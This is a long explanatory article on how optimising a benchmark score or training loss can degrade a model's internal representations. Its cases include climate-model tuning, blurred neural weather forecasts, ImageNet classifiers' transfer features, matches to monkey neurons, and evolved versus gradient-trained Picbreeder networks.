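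A model that sensitive would have warmed far more than the real planet has. The team did not want to restore known errors and had no adjustable aerosol scheme at the time, so they set out to lower the sensitivity to about 3 °C. To estimate the sensitivity overnight, they ran the atmosphere model twice, once with observed sea temperatures and once with the sea 4 °C warmer, and measured how much more energy escaped to space in the warmer run.

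The most effective change made shallow clouds mix more strongly with the surrounding air. In the 7 °C version, low clouds over tropical seas thinned quickly as the climate warmed, which let in more sunlight. Stronger mixing spread these clouds over a greater height, and gains higher up then largely offset their losses near the surface. Mauritsen and Roeckner report that this change did not compromise other aspects of the model.

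Two other changes lowered the sensitivity. Keeping more ice in cold clouds also made the Arctic sea ice too thin, because ice clouds reflect less sunlight than liquid ones. Changing the humidity at which clouds form left too little rain over tropical land. The team settled on a compromise with a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C. The average of 100 simulations with the tuned atmosphere followed the observed warming very closely.

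Mauritsen and Roeckner defend the decision partly by showing that the alternative works less well. In a simplified model with a sensitivity of 7 °C, they strengthened the aerosol cooling until the total warming looked right, but the simulated planet was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then levelled off, while greenhouse warming kept rising, so the two could not cancel throughout. Matching the timing of the warming therefore rules out some compensating errors that matching only the total would allow.

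They also say that they were aiming to match the temperature record and changed the sensitivity only to do so. That is a fair description. They set no targets for the individual cloud feedbacks, though, and acknowledge that these may differ from other estimates. The match with past warming shows that the tuning worked, but it is not independent evidence that the model represents clouds correctly.

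### The modellers' wider reply

Modellers have to choose values for uncertain parameters, and even a decision to leave them alone may depend on how the results look. Mauritsen and Roeckner report that their own institute long saw no need to add aerosol effects on clouds because the simulated warming already looked reasonable. In the 2014 survey, 35% of centres called twentieth-century warming an important target during development, while 30% did not consider it at all.

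Hourdin and colleagues think secrecy is the more serious problem. Some modellers avoid the word "calibration" because they know adjusting a parameter can also hide a defect in a formula. Yet the international comparison of climate models that ran in the early 2010s did not require modelling centres to document their tuning. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a good result is a successful prediction or something the model was tuned to match. Hourdin and colleagues also want centres to keep making different choices, since the spread of results shows how uncertain the models are.

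Disclosure alone doesn't correct a wrong process, so the satellite comparisons matter. A modeller who scored only warming would choose CM3w, but no version passes both the warming and rain tests. Newer methods make it easier to search for settings that pass many tests. *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model* (Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to predict how the model would behave at settings nobody has run. History matching then discards the settings that clash with observations and keeps the rest, so modellers don't have to choose a single set.

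### Why learned weather models blur their forecasts

Weather forecasters now also use neural networks that learn from decades of past weather and contain few or no explicit physical equations. Many of these networks beat physics-based forecasts on standard accuracy scores. Developers commonly train them to minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the forecast and the actual weather at every grid point.

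Suppose a storm will bring 20 mm of rain to one of two towns, with equal probability, and none to the other. A forecaster who predicts 20 mm for one town and none for the other is exactly right half the time. The rest of the time, the forecast is wrong by 20 mm in both towns, so the squared errors add up to 800, and the expected total is 400. A forecaster who predicts 10 mm for both towns is always wrong by 10 mm in each, for a total of 200. The second forecast has half the expected squared error, although it describes an outcome that cannot happen.

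This holds for any uncertain quantity y and forecast f, because

E[(y − f)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − f)².

No forecast can change the first term, and the second is zero only when f is the average of the possible outcomes. The positions of small features become unpredictable first, so averaging removes them first, then blurs larger features at longer lead times. Even a network that computed the exact probability of every outcome would produce this blur.

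Massimo Bonavita of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) examined this in *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2024). He studied forecasts from Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei. Their energy spectra, which show how much of the wind's energy belongs to features of each size, had too little energy at small scales. He also tested physical balance, the relations that should hold between different fields. For example, large-scale winds away from the equator blow nearly parallel to lines of equal pressure, and the small departures from this are closely tied to rising air and rain. Pangu-Weather's forecasts were less consistent with these relations than those of a physics-based model. Bonavita concluded that these shortcomings could explain at least part of Pangu-Weather's advantage on the standard scores.

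Pangu-Weather's developers trained it on absolute errors, for which the best forecast at each point is the median. That can remove even more detail. If a storm will hit one of ten towns, each equally likely, the median forecast for every town is no rain.

### Whether the network learned any physics

Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested the same network in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024) and reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave Pangu-Weather situations unlike its training data, starting from averaged weather and adding one disturbance. When they altered only the pressure pattern in an atmosphere at rest, winds developed and came into balance with it over about six hours. Steady heating in the tropics produced the waves that theory predicts. A weak low-pressure area over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if it started deeper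 than about 5 hectopascals, and never when they removed all the moisture from the air.

A network that had only learned to blur past weather would probably fail these tests, but they mostly concern large, well-understood patterns. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that tiny disturbances in Pangu-Weather failed to grow rapidly the way they do in physics-based models. If the real atmosphere behaved like this, the weather would be predictable indefinitely.

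Bonavita's findings are compatible with those of Hakim and Masanam, because a network can learn how storms develop and still forecast an average when it cannot predict their paths. This case therefore differs from CM3w, in which an identifiable internal process was wrong and the error improved the score. Pangu-Weather's forecasts lack fine detail, which its training did not reward, and this blur alone is not evidence of a faulty internal representation.

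### Changing the target

If the training target causes the blur, a different target should reduce it. Subich and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*. They continued training GraphCast, a Google DeepMind network trained on squared error, with a loss that penalises missing detail separately from misplaced detail. The network could then realistically represent features as small as 160 kilometres, compared with about 1,250 before, and its forecasts of hurricane strength improved. Its design stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the original loss caused the blur.

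Other developers train networks to produce many possible forecasts. A common loss for this is the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better:

E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent forecasts from the network and y is what happened. In the example of the two towns, a network that always predicts 10 mm scores 10 for each town. One that predicts 0 or 20 mm at random, with equal probability, scores 10 − 5 = 5. The sharp forecasts now win.

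The results so far are encouraging. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2025) introduced GenCast, which learns to generate forecasts by removing noise from random fields. GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based set of forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures, and its individual forecasts kept realistic energy spectra even 15 days ahead.

Scoring each town separately doesn't measure whether a network predicts the right combinations of weather across towns. A network that predicted rain in both towns half the time and in neither the other half would score as well as one that always put the storm in a single town. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet and colleagues (2025) trained a network called FGN only on scores for individual locations, yet it also captured how the weather at different places varies together. In FGN, the same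 few random numbers influence the forecast everywhere on the globe, which makes it hard for the network to vary each place independently. This design constraint improved a property that wasn't scored, much as a constraint improved energy conservation in the models of molecules.

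## Do image classifiers with higher scores have worse features?

An image classifier outputs only a category, so lost detail isn't visible in its output as it is in a blurred weather forecast. Researchers who suspect that its hidden layers have lost detail have to test those layers directly, usually by using them for another task.

Most of these tests use networks trained on ImageNet. Its standard version has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, some as specific as a dog breed. A network's score is the percentage of new photographs for which its first choice of category is correct. Replications with new pictures suggest that the gains in this score over the years were real, but they don't show whether the networks' features got better or worse.

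ResNet-50 turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers in its last hidden layer. These numbers are the photograph's features. A final layer then gives every category a score,

z = Wx + b,

where x is the list of features, W holds a weight for each pairing of a feature with a category, and b is a constant for each category. The network chooses the category with the highest score.

Suppose a museum wants to sort photographs of beetles. It can freeze the ImageNet network and train only a new final layer on the features the network produces for the photographs. Or it can fine-tune the network, which means starting from the ImageNet parameters and training every layer on the photographs. Freezing is a stricter test of the original features, because fine-tuning can repair features that were unsuitable at the start.

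### Better designs, worse settings

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested the common belief that networks with higher ImageNet scores are also better for other tasks. They compared 16 networks, whose ImageNet accuracies ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other image datasets, including foods, birds, cars, aircraft and textures. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new tasks was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 with fine-tuning, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

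This is strong evidence for the optimistic view, but the correlation of 0.99 depends on how the networks were trained. Kornblith and colleagues obtained it after retraining all 16 networks with the same settings. When they used the publicly released versions instead, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant.

They traced the difference to four settings that the developers of the Inception networks had chosen and others had copied. One was label smoothing. Normally, the training target for a picture of a beagle is 100% beagle, but with label smoothing it might be 90%, with the rest spread evenly over all the categories. Another was dropout, which randomly switches off some features at each training step. The third was an extra classifier attached partway through the network, and the last was leaving out a scaling parameter. These settings changed ImageNet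 accuracy by less than one percentage point, but with frozen features they changed accuracy on the new tasks by about as much as switching from the best of the 16 networks to the worst.

Developers had tuned the public versions for the benchmark, so these are arguably the more relevant test of how optimising the score affects features. The retrained versions show that designs which do well on ImageNet also tend to learn good features when trained without these settings.

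Some of the benefit has little to do with the ImageNet features. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned Inception v4 on a collection of car models, it reached 93.3%, compared with 92.7% when they trained it from random starting values. On aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. Across the five larger collections, designs with higher ImageNet scores also tended to do better when trained from scratch (correlation 0.86). A high score can therefore be a sign of a design that learns well, even if the features it learned on ImageNet are of little use elsewhere.

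### Losses that raise the score and spoil the features

The 2020 study of loss functions followed up this finding. Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight times each. The network's design and the photographs stayed the same, so differences in the features came from the losses and their settings. The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities and penalises the network for giving the correct category, c, a low one:

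loss = −log(exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k)).

The alternatives change the training target, limit the size of the scores or calculate the scores differently. This table shows six of the nine. Class separation is an index explained below, and all the other figures are accuracies in per cent. The last column shows the average accuracy across eight other collections.

| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Food, frozen | Cars, frozen | Average, fine-tuned |
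|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 86.3 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 85.6 |

Softmax has the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the best frozen features for both food and cars. Cosine softmax scores 0.9 percentage points higher than softmax on ImageNet, but its frozen features score 23.6 points lower on cars. After fine-tuning, both reach 91.3% on cars.

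Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks' layers using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of pictures. The networks' early and middle layers were much alike whichever loss they were trained with, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third of the network. Fine-tuning changes those late layers a great deal, which would explain why it usually removes most of the disadvantage. An exception was SUN397, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches, on which the fine-tuned cosine network reached 56.9%, against 63.4% for softmax.

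### How tighter classes lose detail

Kornblith and colleagues explain the damage by how tightly the last hidden layer packs pictures of the same category. They treat each picture's features as an arrow and define the distance between two pictures as one minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Two arrows in the same direction have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1. The class-separation index is

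R² = 1 − d_within / d_total,

where d_within is the average distance between pictures of the same category and d_total is the average distance between pictures of any categories. If the average distance is 0.3 within categories and 0.6 overall, R² is 0.5. If the distance within categories shrinks to 0.1 and the overall distance stays the same, R² rises to 0.83.

ImageNet has a category for convertibles but none for particular makes of convertible. A network can give BMW and Audi convertibles nearly identical features without lowering its benchmark score, and doing so may raise the score, because a tight cluster is easier to distinguish from other categories. But someone who later wants to use those features to tell the two makes apart needs the differences that the network has removed.

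A small difference may still be usable, since a new final layer could magnify it with large weights. Kornblith and colleagues penalised large weights, but they chose the strength of the penalty by checking accuracy on held-out pictures, so the new layer could have used large weights if these had helped. It still did badly. A second method, which gives each picture the label of its nearest neighbours, also did worse with the tightly packed features on most tasks. The missing detail may survive in a more complicated form, but neither of these simple methods could recover it.

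The best evidence that packing causes the damage comes from an experiment that varies one setting, the temperature τ in cosine softmax. In cosine softmax, a category's score is the cosine between the picture's features and the category's weights, divided by τ. If the other 999 categories have equal cosines, the correct category's cosine must be 0.1 higher than theirs to give it a probability of about 96% at τ = 0.01, and 0.5 higher at τ = 0.05. Raising the temperature therefore pushes the network to align the features of each category's pictures much more closely.

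| Temperature | ImageNet (%) | Class separation | Cars, frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 62.9 |
| 0.03 | 77.5 | 0.475 | 51.8 |
| 0.05 | 77.6 | 0.634 | 38.6 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 25.7 |

Between 0.01 and 0.05, the ImageNet score rises by 2.7 points while accuracy on cars falls by 24.3. This fits the claim of harm, because the researchers changed one setting and saw both effects. Beyond 0.05, tighter packing continues to worsen the features but no longer raises the ImageNet score.

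The exceptions also fit the explanation. On a collection of cat and dog breeds, frozen features from label smoothing scored slightly higher than those from softmax, 92.9% against 92.0%. Of the 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet categories, so ImageNet training had already rewarded most of the distinctions the new task needed. Tightly packed features were also better when Kornblith and colleagues discarded the final layer and relearned the original 1,000 categories from 40,000 pictures. They describe such features as overfit to the categories rather than to the training pictures. Tests that use new pictures from the same categories, like those that vindicated ImageNet scores, could not detect this kind of overfitting.

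Classifiers can, however, score higher without tighter packing. Randomly altering the training pictures, a common way to add variety to a limited collection, improved accuracy with little change in class separation. The 2018 comparison also found designs that improved both the score and the features. Only some ways of raising the score harm the features, and the harm mostly affects people who use the last layers unchanged.

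Both sets of experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Kornblith and colleagues thought that larger datasets with more varied labels might weaken the trade-off, because a network trained to distinguish makes of car has to keep information about how they differ.

### Which picture looks more alike?

Engineers also use the features of ImageNet classifiers to estimate how similar two pictures look to people, which helps them judge programs that sharpen or compress photographs. Adding up the differences between pixels works poorly, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes almost every pixel without making the picture look different.

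*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) compared 722 networks, including Vision Transformers, with a collection of human judgements called BAPPS. (This is not the Kumar who wrote about fractured representations.) Each person saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, perhaps one blurred and one noisy, and chose the copy that was closer to the original. The researchers used each network's hidden layers to calculate which copy was closer, then scored the network on its agreement with people. If four out of five people chose the blurred copy, a network earned 80 points for choosing it and 20 for choosing the other.

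The range of possible scores is narrow. Guessing would score 50, an untrained network scored 64.3, and the ceiling is 73.9 because people disagree with each other. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 68.9. None of the modern networks beat it with their default settings, and those more accurate on ImageNet scored lower. ResNet-18, at 52.0% on ImageNet, scored 68.5, while EfficientNet-B5, at 66.3%, scored 67.2. These ImageNet accuracies are low because Kumar and colleagues trained the networks on images 64 pixels across, to match the human experiment.

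When they made the networks much shallower, the relation was an inverted U. Agreement with people rose with accuracy up to a six-layer ResNet, which scored 69.1, and then fell. After the peak, the correlation between accuracy and agreement was −0.84.

The same thing happened within a single network as it trained. The agreement of the 200-layer ResNet-200 was 64.3 before training, rose to 69.5 in the first few passes through the training pictures, and then fell to 67.6, losing more than a third of its gain. Agreement dropped at the points where the training schedule made accuracy jump. Varying the width of the networks or the penalty on large parameters also produced inverted Us. Label smoothing and dropout did not, and dropout lowered both accuracy and agreement.

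Kumar and colleagues then looked for other explanations for the decline. Their original comparison matched features position by position, which penalises a network that tolerates small shifts, so they tried two ways of comparing whole pictures. Both raised the scores, and one brought a six-layer network to 70.2, as good as the best earlier network trained directly on the human judgements. But the inverted U remained. The best hidden layer of a deep network was also worse than the best layer of a shallow one, so averaging over unsuitable layers did not cause the decline.

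The evidence didn't support another possible explanation, that good classifiers become insensitive to blur and noise because these don't change what a picture shows. As ResNet-200 trained, its agreement with people fell, but the gap between the distances it gave to the nearer and farther copies stayed roughly constant. Training on fewer categories narrowed the difference between shallow and deep networks without removing it. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the cause was still unclear.

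To help separate missing information from unsuitable weighting, they trained a simple layer on top of each network's features to match the human judgements, which let the network give more weight to the features people care about. The six-layer network's lead over ResNet-200 shrank from 1.5 points to 0.8, so about half of the difference was due to weighting. The rest may be lost detail, or detail in a form that a simple layer cannot use. Neither would make ResNet-200 a worse classifier, but someone judging image quality would do better with features from a network that scores lower on ImageNet.

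### Networks and monkey neurons

Neuroscientists became interested in image classifiers about ten years ago, when they found that the classifiers' hidden units could predict how neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex respond to pictures. More accurate classifiers gave better predictions. Many took this as support for the theory that evolution had shaped this part of the brain to recognise objects.

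Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that the relation had reversed among the best classifiers. They first saw the decline in three sets of recordings on Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for models of the brain. They then compared 135 networks with recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 photographs repeatedly, in different positions, so the researchers could tell which parts of a photograph made each neuron respond. As in their later work, they scored each network by how well a linear fit from its units predicted the neurons' responses, keeping the score from its best layer.

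The decline they report is in the best match any network achieved at a given accuracy. Their numerical example is less dramatic than their title, since it shows only a lack of improvement. A small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%. Vision Transformers, networks trained on more data and networks trained without labels all had the same limit. The neurons came from areas that respond strongly to faces, which are not an ImageNet category, but the three Brain-Score datasets, which came from object-selective neurons, gave the same result.

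The recordings also suggest what had changed in highly accurate networks. The units that best matched the monkeys' neurons often responded to the background, while the neurons themselves responded mainly to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces.

Linsley and colleagues reduced the mismatch by training the networks differently. In an online game called ClickMe, people had marked the parts of about 200,000 ImageNet photographs that they found most useful for recognising the object. In a method they call harmonisation, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalised a network when the parts of a photograph that most affected its answer differed from the parts people had marked. Six harmonised networks with very different designs predicted neural responses in all three recorded areas significantly better than the best ordinary network.

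Harmonised networks still explained only 50–60% of the variation in the neurons' responses. But their success counts against the idea that accuracy itself makes a network less like the brain, or that these designs can't match it better. Something about ordinary training seems to cause the poorer match, but the experiment doesn't show what, because harmonisation adds new information about people as well as changing the target.

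In a 2025 analysis of newer networks, Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal on Brain-Score. The networks' match to neurons improved until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined. At the peak, they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. When the researchers compared the networks directly with the ClickMe maps, the closest match was a ResNet trained to resist deliberately misleading pictures. Among more accurate networks, the resemblance fell steeply as the networks came to rely on background textures and even on written labels in the photographs.

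*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) uses a different method, comparing how strongly each picture pushes the network and the monkey's neurons towards one category or another. Across 43 ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to resemble the neurons less, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and resemblance.

### A plateau when the training is controlled

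All of those comparisons used networks that other people had trained, in many different ways. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the design, the size and the number of pictures. They compared them with recordings from four visual areas and with the mistakes that primates make when recognising objects. Their formula for the match with neurons is

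S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16),

where C is the amount of computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, and a score of 1 is the highest possible. Each tenfold increase in computing closes about 31% of the remaining gap to 0.48. The match therefore levels off, but it does not fall. Plotting it against accuracy also gave a curve that flattened.

The match with primate behaviour kept improving. In the fitted formula it slowly approaches a perfect score, with each tenfold increase in computing closing about 13% of the remaining gap. So larger networks made more of the mistakes that primates make, even though their hidden layers stopped becoming more like primate brains.

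Gokce and Schrimpf's networks may not have been accurate enough to reach the decline that Linsley and colleagues found. The two researchers trained them mostly on ImageNet and a collection of similar size, while some of the newest networks had learned from billions of pictures. The recordings are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because both teams used the same inferotemporal recordings from Brain-Score for part of their work. Averaging over four areas doesn't explain it well either, since Gokce and Schrimpf found that extra computing improved the match to inferotemporal cortex more than the match to earlier areas.

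Training settings might also matter, as they did for frozen features. Linsley and colleagues did not test choices such as label smoothing in 2025. But training settings can only be part of the answer, because Gokce and Schrimpf trained two of their network families with the original developers' settings.

The score for predicting neurons is also a proxy for how closely a network resembles the brain. Gokce and Schrimpf found that some types of network matched the recordings fairly well before any training. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) found that, in some comparisons, trained and untrained networks predicted human brain responses about equally well but captured different parts of them. A network's score could therefore stay the same while its resemblance to the brain changed, and a fall of a few points doesn't show which features became less brain-like.

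### Would a new final layer bring the detail back?

A network can give bad answers even when its features are good. Most ImageNet photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding the fish. A network may have good features for both the fish and the fisherman, but its final layer may give the fisherman too much weight.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this idea on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In 95% of the training pictures, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land. A network trained on them averaged 98.1% accuracy on pictures in the usual proportions, but only 74.9% on its worst combination of bird and background. The researchers then kept all the features and trained a new final layer on a small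 set of pictures in which every combination was equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%, while the average fell to 94.2%.

They also trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy was only 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its lowest accuracy for either type of bird was 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network therefore had features for birds, even though it had relied on the backgrounds.

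However, all these networks had trained on ImageNet first, and might have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on networks that had not trained on ImageNet. They built pictures with an easy clue in the top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a harder one in the bottom half, such as a car or a truck. When the two clues agreed in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new final layer could classify the harder one almost as well as a network trained on it alone. When they always agreed and the harder clue was a car or a truck, the new layer could not do this. A network can therefore fail to learn a useful feature if an easier one always gives the right answer.

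Real classifiers seem to fall between these cases. ImageNet networks tend to classify images by texture, whereas people use shape. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, a standard ResNet-50 went by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its final layer on images without natural textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The final layer accounted for some of the preference for texture, and earlier layers accounted for the rest.

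Later studies had mixed results. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training produced features nearly as good as those from methods designed to avoid misleading clues. The network's design and earlier training also made a large difference. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried retraining the final layer on medical data. They found that the new layer could help the worst-affected group but still relied on misleading clues.

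None of this improves the case for the frozen features in the loss-function experiments, because those tests already included training a new final layer. The cosine network classified only 36.7% of the cars correctly, even with a final layer trained on cars. This is the clearest case of a network scoring higher but losing information, at least in a form that a simple classifier can read, and only the late layers lose it.

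The comparisons with monkeys also used a new linear readout from whichever layer worked best, so a badly weighted final layer can't explain the mismatch. But a poor match with neurons doesn't mean a network has lost information about the picture. A network that responds to the fisherman as well as the tench may have more information than one that responds only to the tench. Responding to the fisherman is a defect only if the network will be used on pictures of tench without one, such as those taken underwater.

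## Can two networks give the same outputs and differ inside?

Two image classifiers with the same score may still treat untested photographs differently, and nobody can check every possible photograph. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by studying networks so small that a single image shows their entire output.

### A picture of every neuron

Each of these networks draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre as input, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel in a 256 by 256 grid produces the whole picture. Recording the value of one hidden neuron at every pixel produces another picture, so anyone can see how the network builds its final image from the patterns in each layer.

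For example, some neurons apply the bell-shaped function 2e^(−x²) − 1, which equals about 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If the rest of the network receives the horizontal coordinate x only through such a neuron, the left half of the picture must mirror the right, and one set of weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons) draws both eyes. But a network could also draw each eye with separate weights and produce the same picture.

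Kumar and colleagues took a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the program mutated the parents' networks to produce the next 15, changing some weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and other people could breed from it further. The site set no target. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th rounds, and they looked like a face before they looked like a skull.

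Networks that evolve this way have irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in standard layers, adding neurons that pass values along unchanged so that the computation stayed the same. They then gave a second network the same layers but random weights, and trained it to copy the skull using 100,000 steps of gradient descent, the standard training method. The two pictures look identical.

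### The same skull, drawn two ways

In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appear in the early layers and persist to the end. Separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contains 24 distinct patterns, and the remaining neurons repeat them. The trained network contains far more patterns, many of them busy and irregular, and the two sides of the skull do not match until the output layer.

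Kumar and colleagues call the trained network fractured because it computes the two sides of the skull separately, and entangled because its parts interfere with each other. They compare it to badly organised software in which programmers have pasted slightly different versions of the same code into many files.

Kumar and colleagues showed the entanglement with weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight over a range of values, kept all the others fixed and redrew the picture each time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink. In the trained network, the sweeps broke the symmetry and distorted the picture in meaningless ways. In choosing which sweeps to print, they tried to show both networks at their best while staying representative, and they published the full set online.

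The same contrast appears between the evolved and trained networks for a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side without changing the rest of the apple. In the trained apple network, a weight that changes the size of the apple also changes the stem, and another changes the colour of the stem along with the background.

The evolved networks use an unusual mixture of functions, including sines and bell curves, which might have made them hard to train. Kumar and colleagues therefore also trained networks made only of ReLU neurons, a common type that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. These networks were disordered too. In the ReLU skull network, many hidden patterns look like skulls covered in fine ripples, which cancel out in the final picture. Unlike compensating errors, these ripples are not necessarily mistakes.

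Alternatively, the trained network may be orderly but store its features in combinations of neurons. Suppose a is a tidy pattern for the eyes and b is a tidy pattern for the mouth, and one neuron holds a + b while another holds a − b. Both neurons look muddled, but their sum is 2a and their difference is 2b. Kumar and colleagues looked for such combinations with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that vary most across the picture. The resulting patterns were slightly tidier, but still far less tidy than those of the evolved network.

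Principal component analysis tries only one set of combinations, so Kumar and colleagues also changed groups of weights together in random directions. This is equivalent to sweeping a single weight after randomly recombining the neurons in a layer. These changes still altered the evolved network's output in meaningful ways that respected the symmetry, while they still distorted the trained network's output. The disorder is therefore probably not just an effect of looking at neurons one at a time, though some more complicated recombination might reveal hidden order.

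### Why disorder might matter later

Kumar and colleagues think the internal difference will matter when someone wants the network to do something new, even though both networks draw the skull perfectly.

They argue that a disordered network will generalise badly where training examples are scarce. A network with one general method of adding can apply it to unfamiliar things, but if it has several narrow methods for familiar things, none of them may fit. Disorder should also limit creativity, because inventing something usually means changing one feature while keeping others. For example, imagining a butterfly with one small wing requires shrinking the whole pattern on that wing. Finally, disorder should slow further learning. If a network does arithmetic one way for calculus and another way for physics, improving the first will not help the second.

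The weight sweeps give some support to the argument about creativity, since small changes to the evolved network produce new and plausible faces. The other two arguments remain predictions. The trained network learned from every pixel used in the comparison, which left no new cases for testing generalisation. Kumar and colleagues also didn't train either network further to draw a second picture. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two of the four authors, have since prepared a technical report arguing that orderly networks resist forgetting, but it was forthcoming in 2026.

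Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning causes the difference. The skull's ancestors were symmetric before they had eyes, so every later feature built on that symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent had the finished skull as its target from the start, and it could lower its error by correcting each side separately. They point out that a language model learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time from the same text. It needs some arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough, so it may develop a makeshift version just for calculus.

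### What else differed between the networks

Like any matched pair, the skull networks cannot show that optimisation made a representation worse, because the trained network started from random weights and had no tidier representation to degrade. It's also unclear what made the evolved network orderly, since it grew from a small network, had no target, and had ancestors chosen by people. Brian Woolley and Stanley separated some of these factors in 2011. They used the evolutionary method behind Picbreeder, in which networks grow, but made a finished Picbreeder image the explicit target and left out the human breeders. According to Kumar and colleagues, the resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that gradient descent is not the only cause of untidy networks, because evolution towards a fixed target also seems to produce them. But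 a larger network is not necessarily a fractured one, and the experiment removed the breeders and introduced the target at the same time, so it cannot separate the effects of those two changes.

The breeders may have mattered a great deal. Kumar and colleagues note that people tend to find symmetry attractive, and symmetry is also one of the main signs the researchers use to judge whether a network is orderly. Breeding probably gives the evolved networks an advantage in weight sweeps too. Each round on Picbreeder changed some weights and showed a person the results, and a picture whose offspring were mostly noise would have been a poor choice for breeding. The surviving networks had therefore passed something like a weight sweep many times. Gradient descent never rewarded the trained network for producing a good picture after a change to its weights.

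One way to examine the role of human taste would be to compare networks bred by people with networks bred by AI models. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text, replace the human breeders. The experiment was designed to test whether AI systems can discover new things without a set goal, but networks from such an experiment could also be used for this comparison.

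The evolved and trained networks also differ in their wiring. Even after Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in layers, it used only some of the available connections, whereas the trained network could use all of them. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that wiring affects whether gradient descent finds compositional solutions, in which a network reuses meaningful parts in new combinations. Gradient descent found these solutions only at certain depths, which depended on the target, and only in some sparse networks. Removing many connections was not enough, because it mattered a lot which ones remained. Outside this narrow range, training reached fractured solutions.

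Kumar and colleagues also used gradient descent to train a network with the same sparse wiring as the original evolved skull network. Training got stuck in all three attempts and never reproduced the skull, so the test could not show whether sparse wiring would have produced order.

In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) makes the more sweeping claim that training a network to minimise its average error systematically produces fractured, entangled representations. He argues that such training puts little pressure on the network to match the causal structure of what it models. The paper sets out a mathematical framework and leaves experiments for later. A lack of pressure would explain why these representations can arise, but not why training would systematically produce them.

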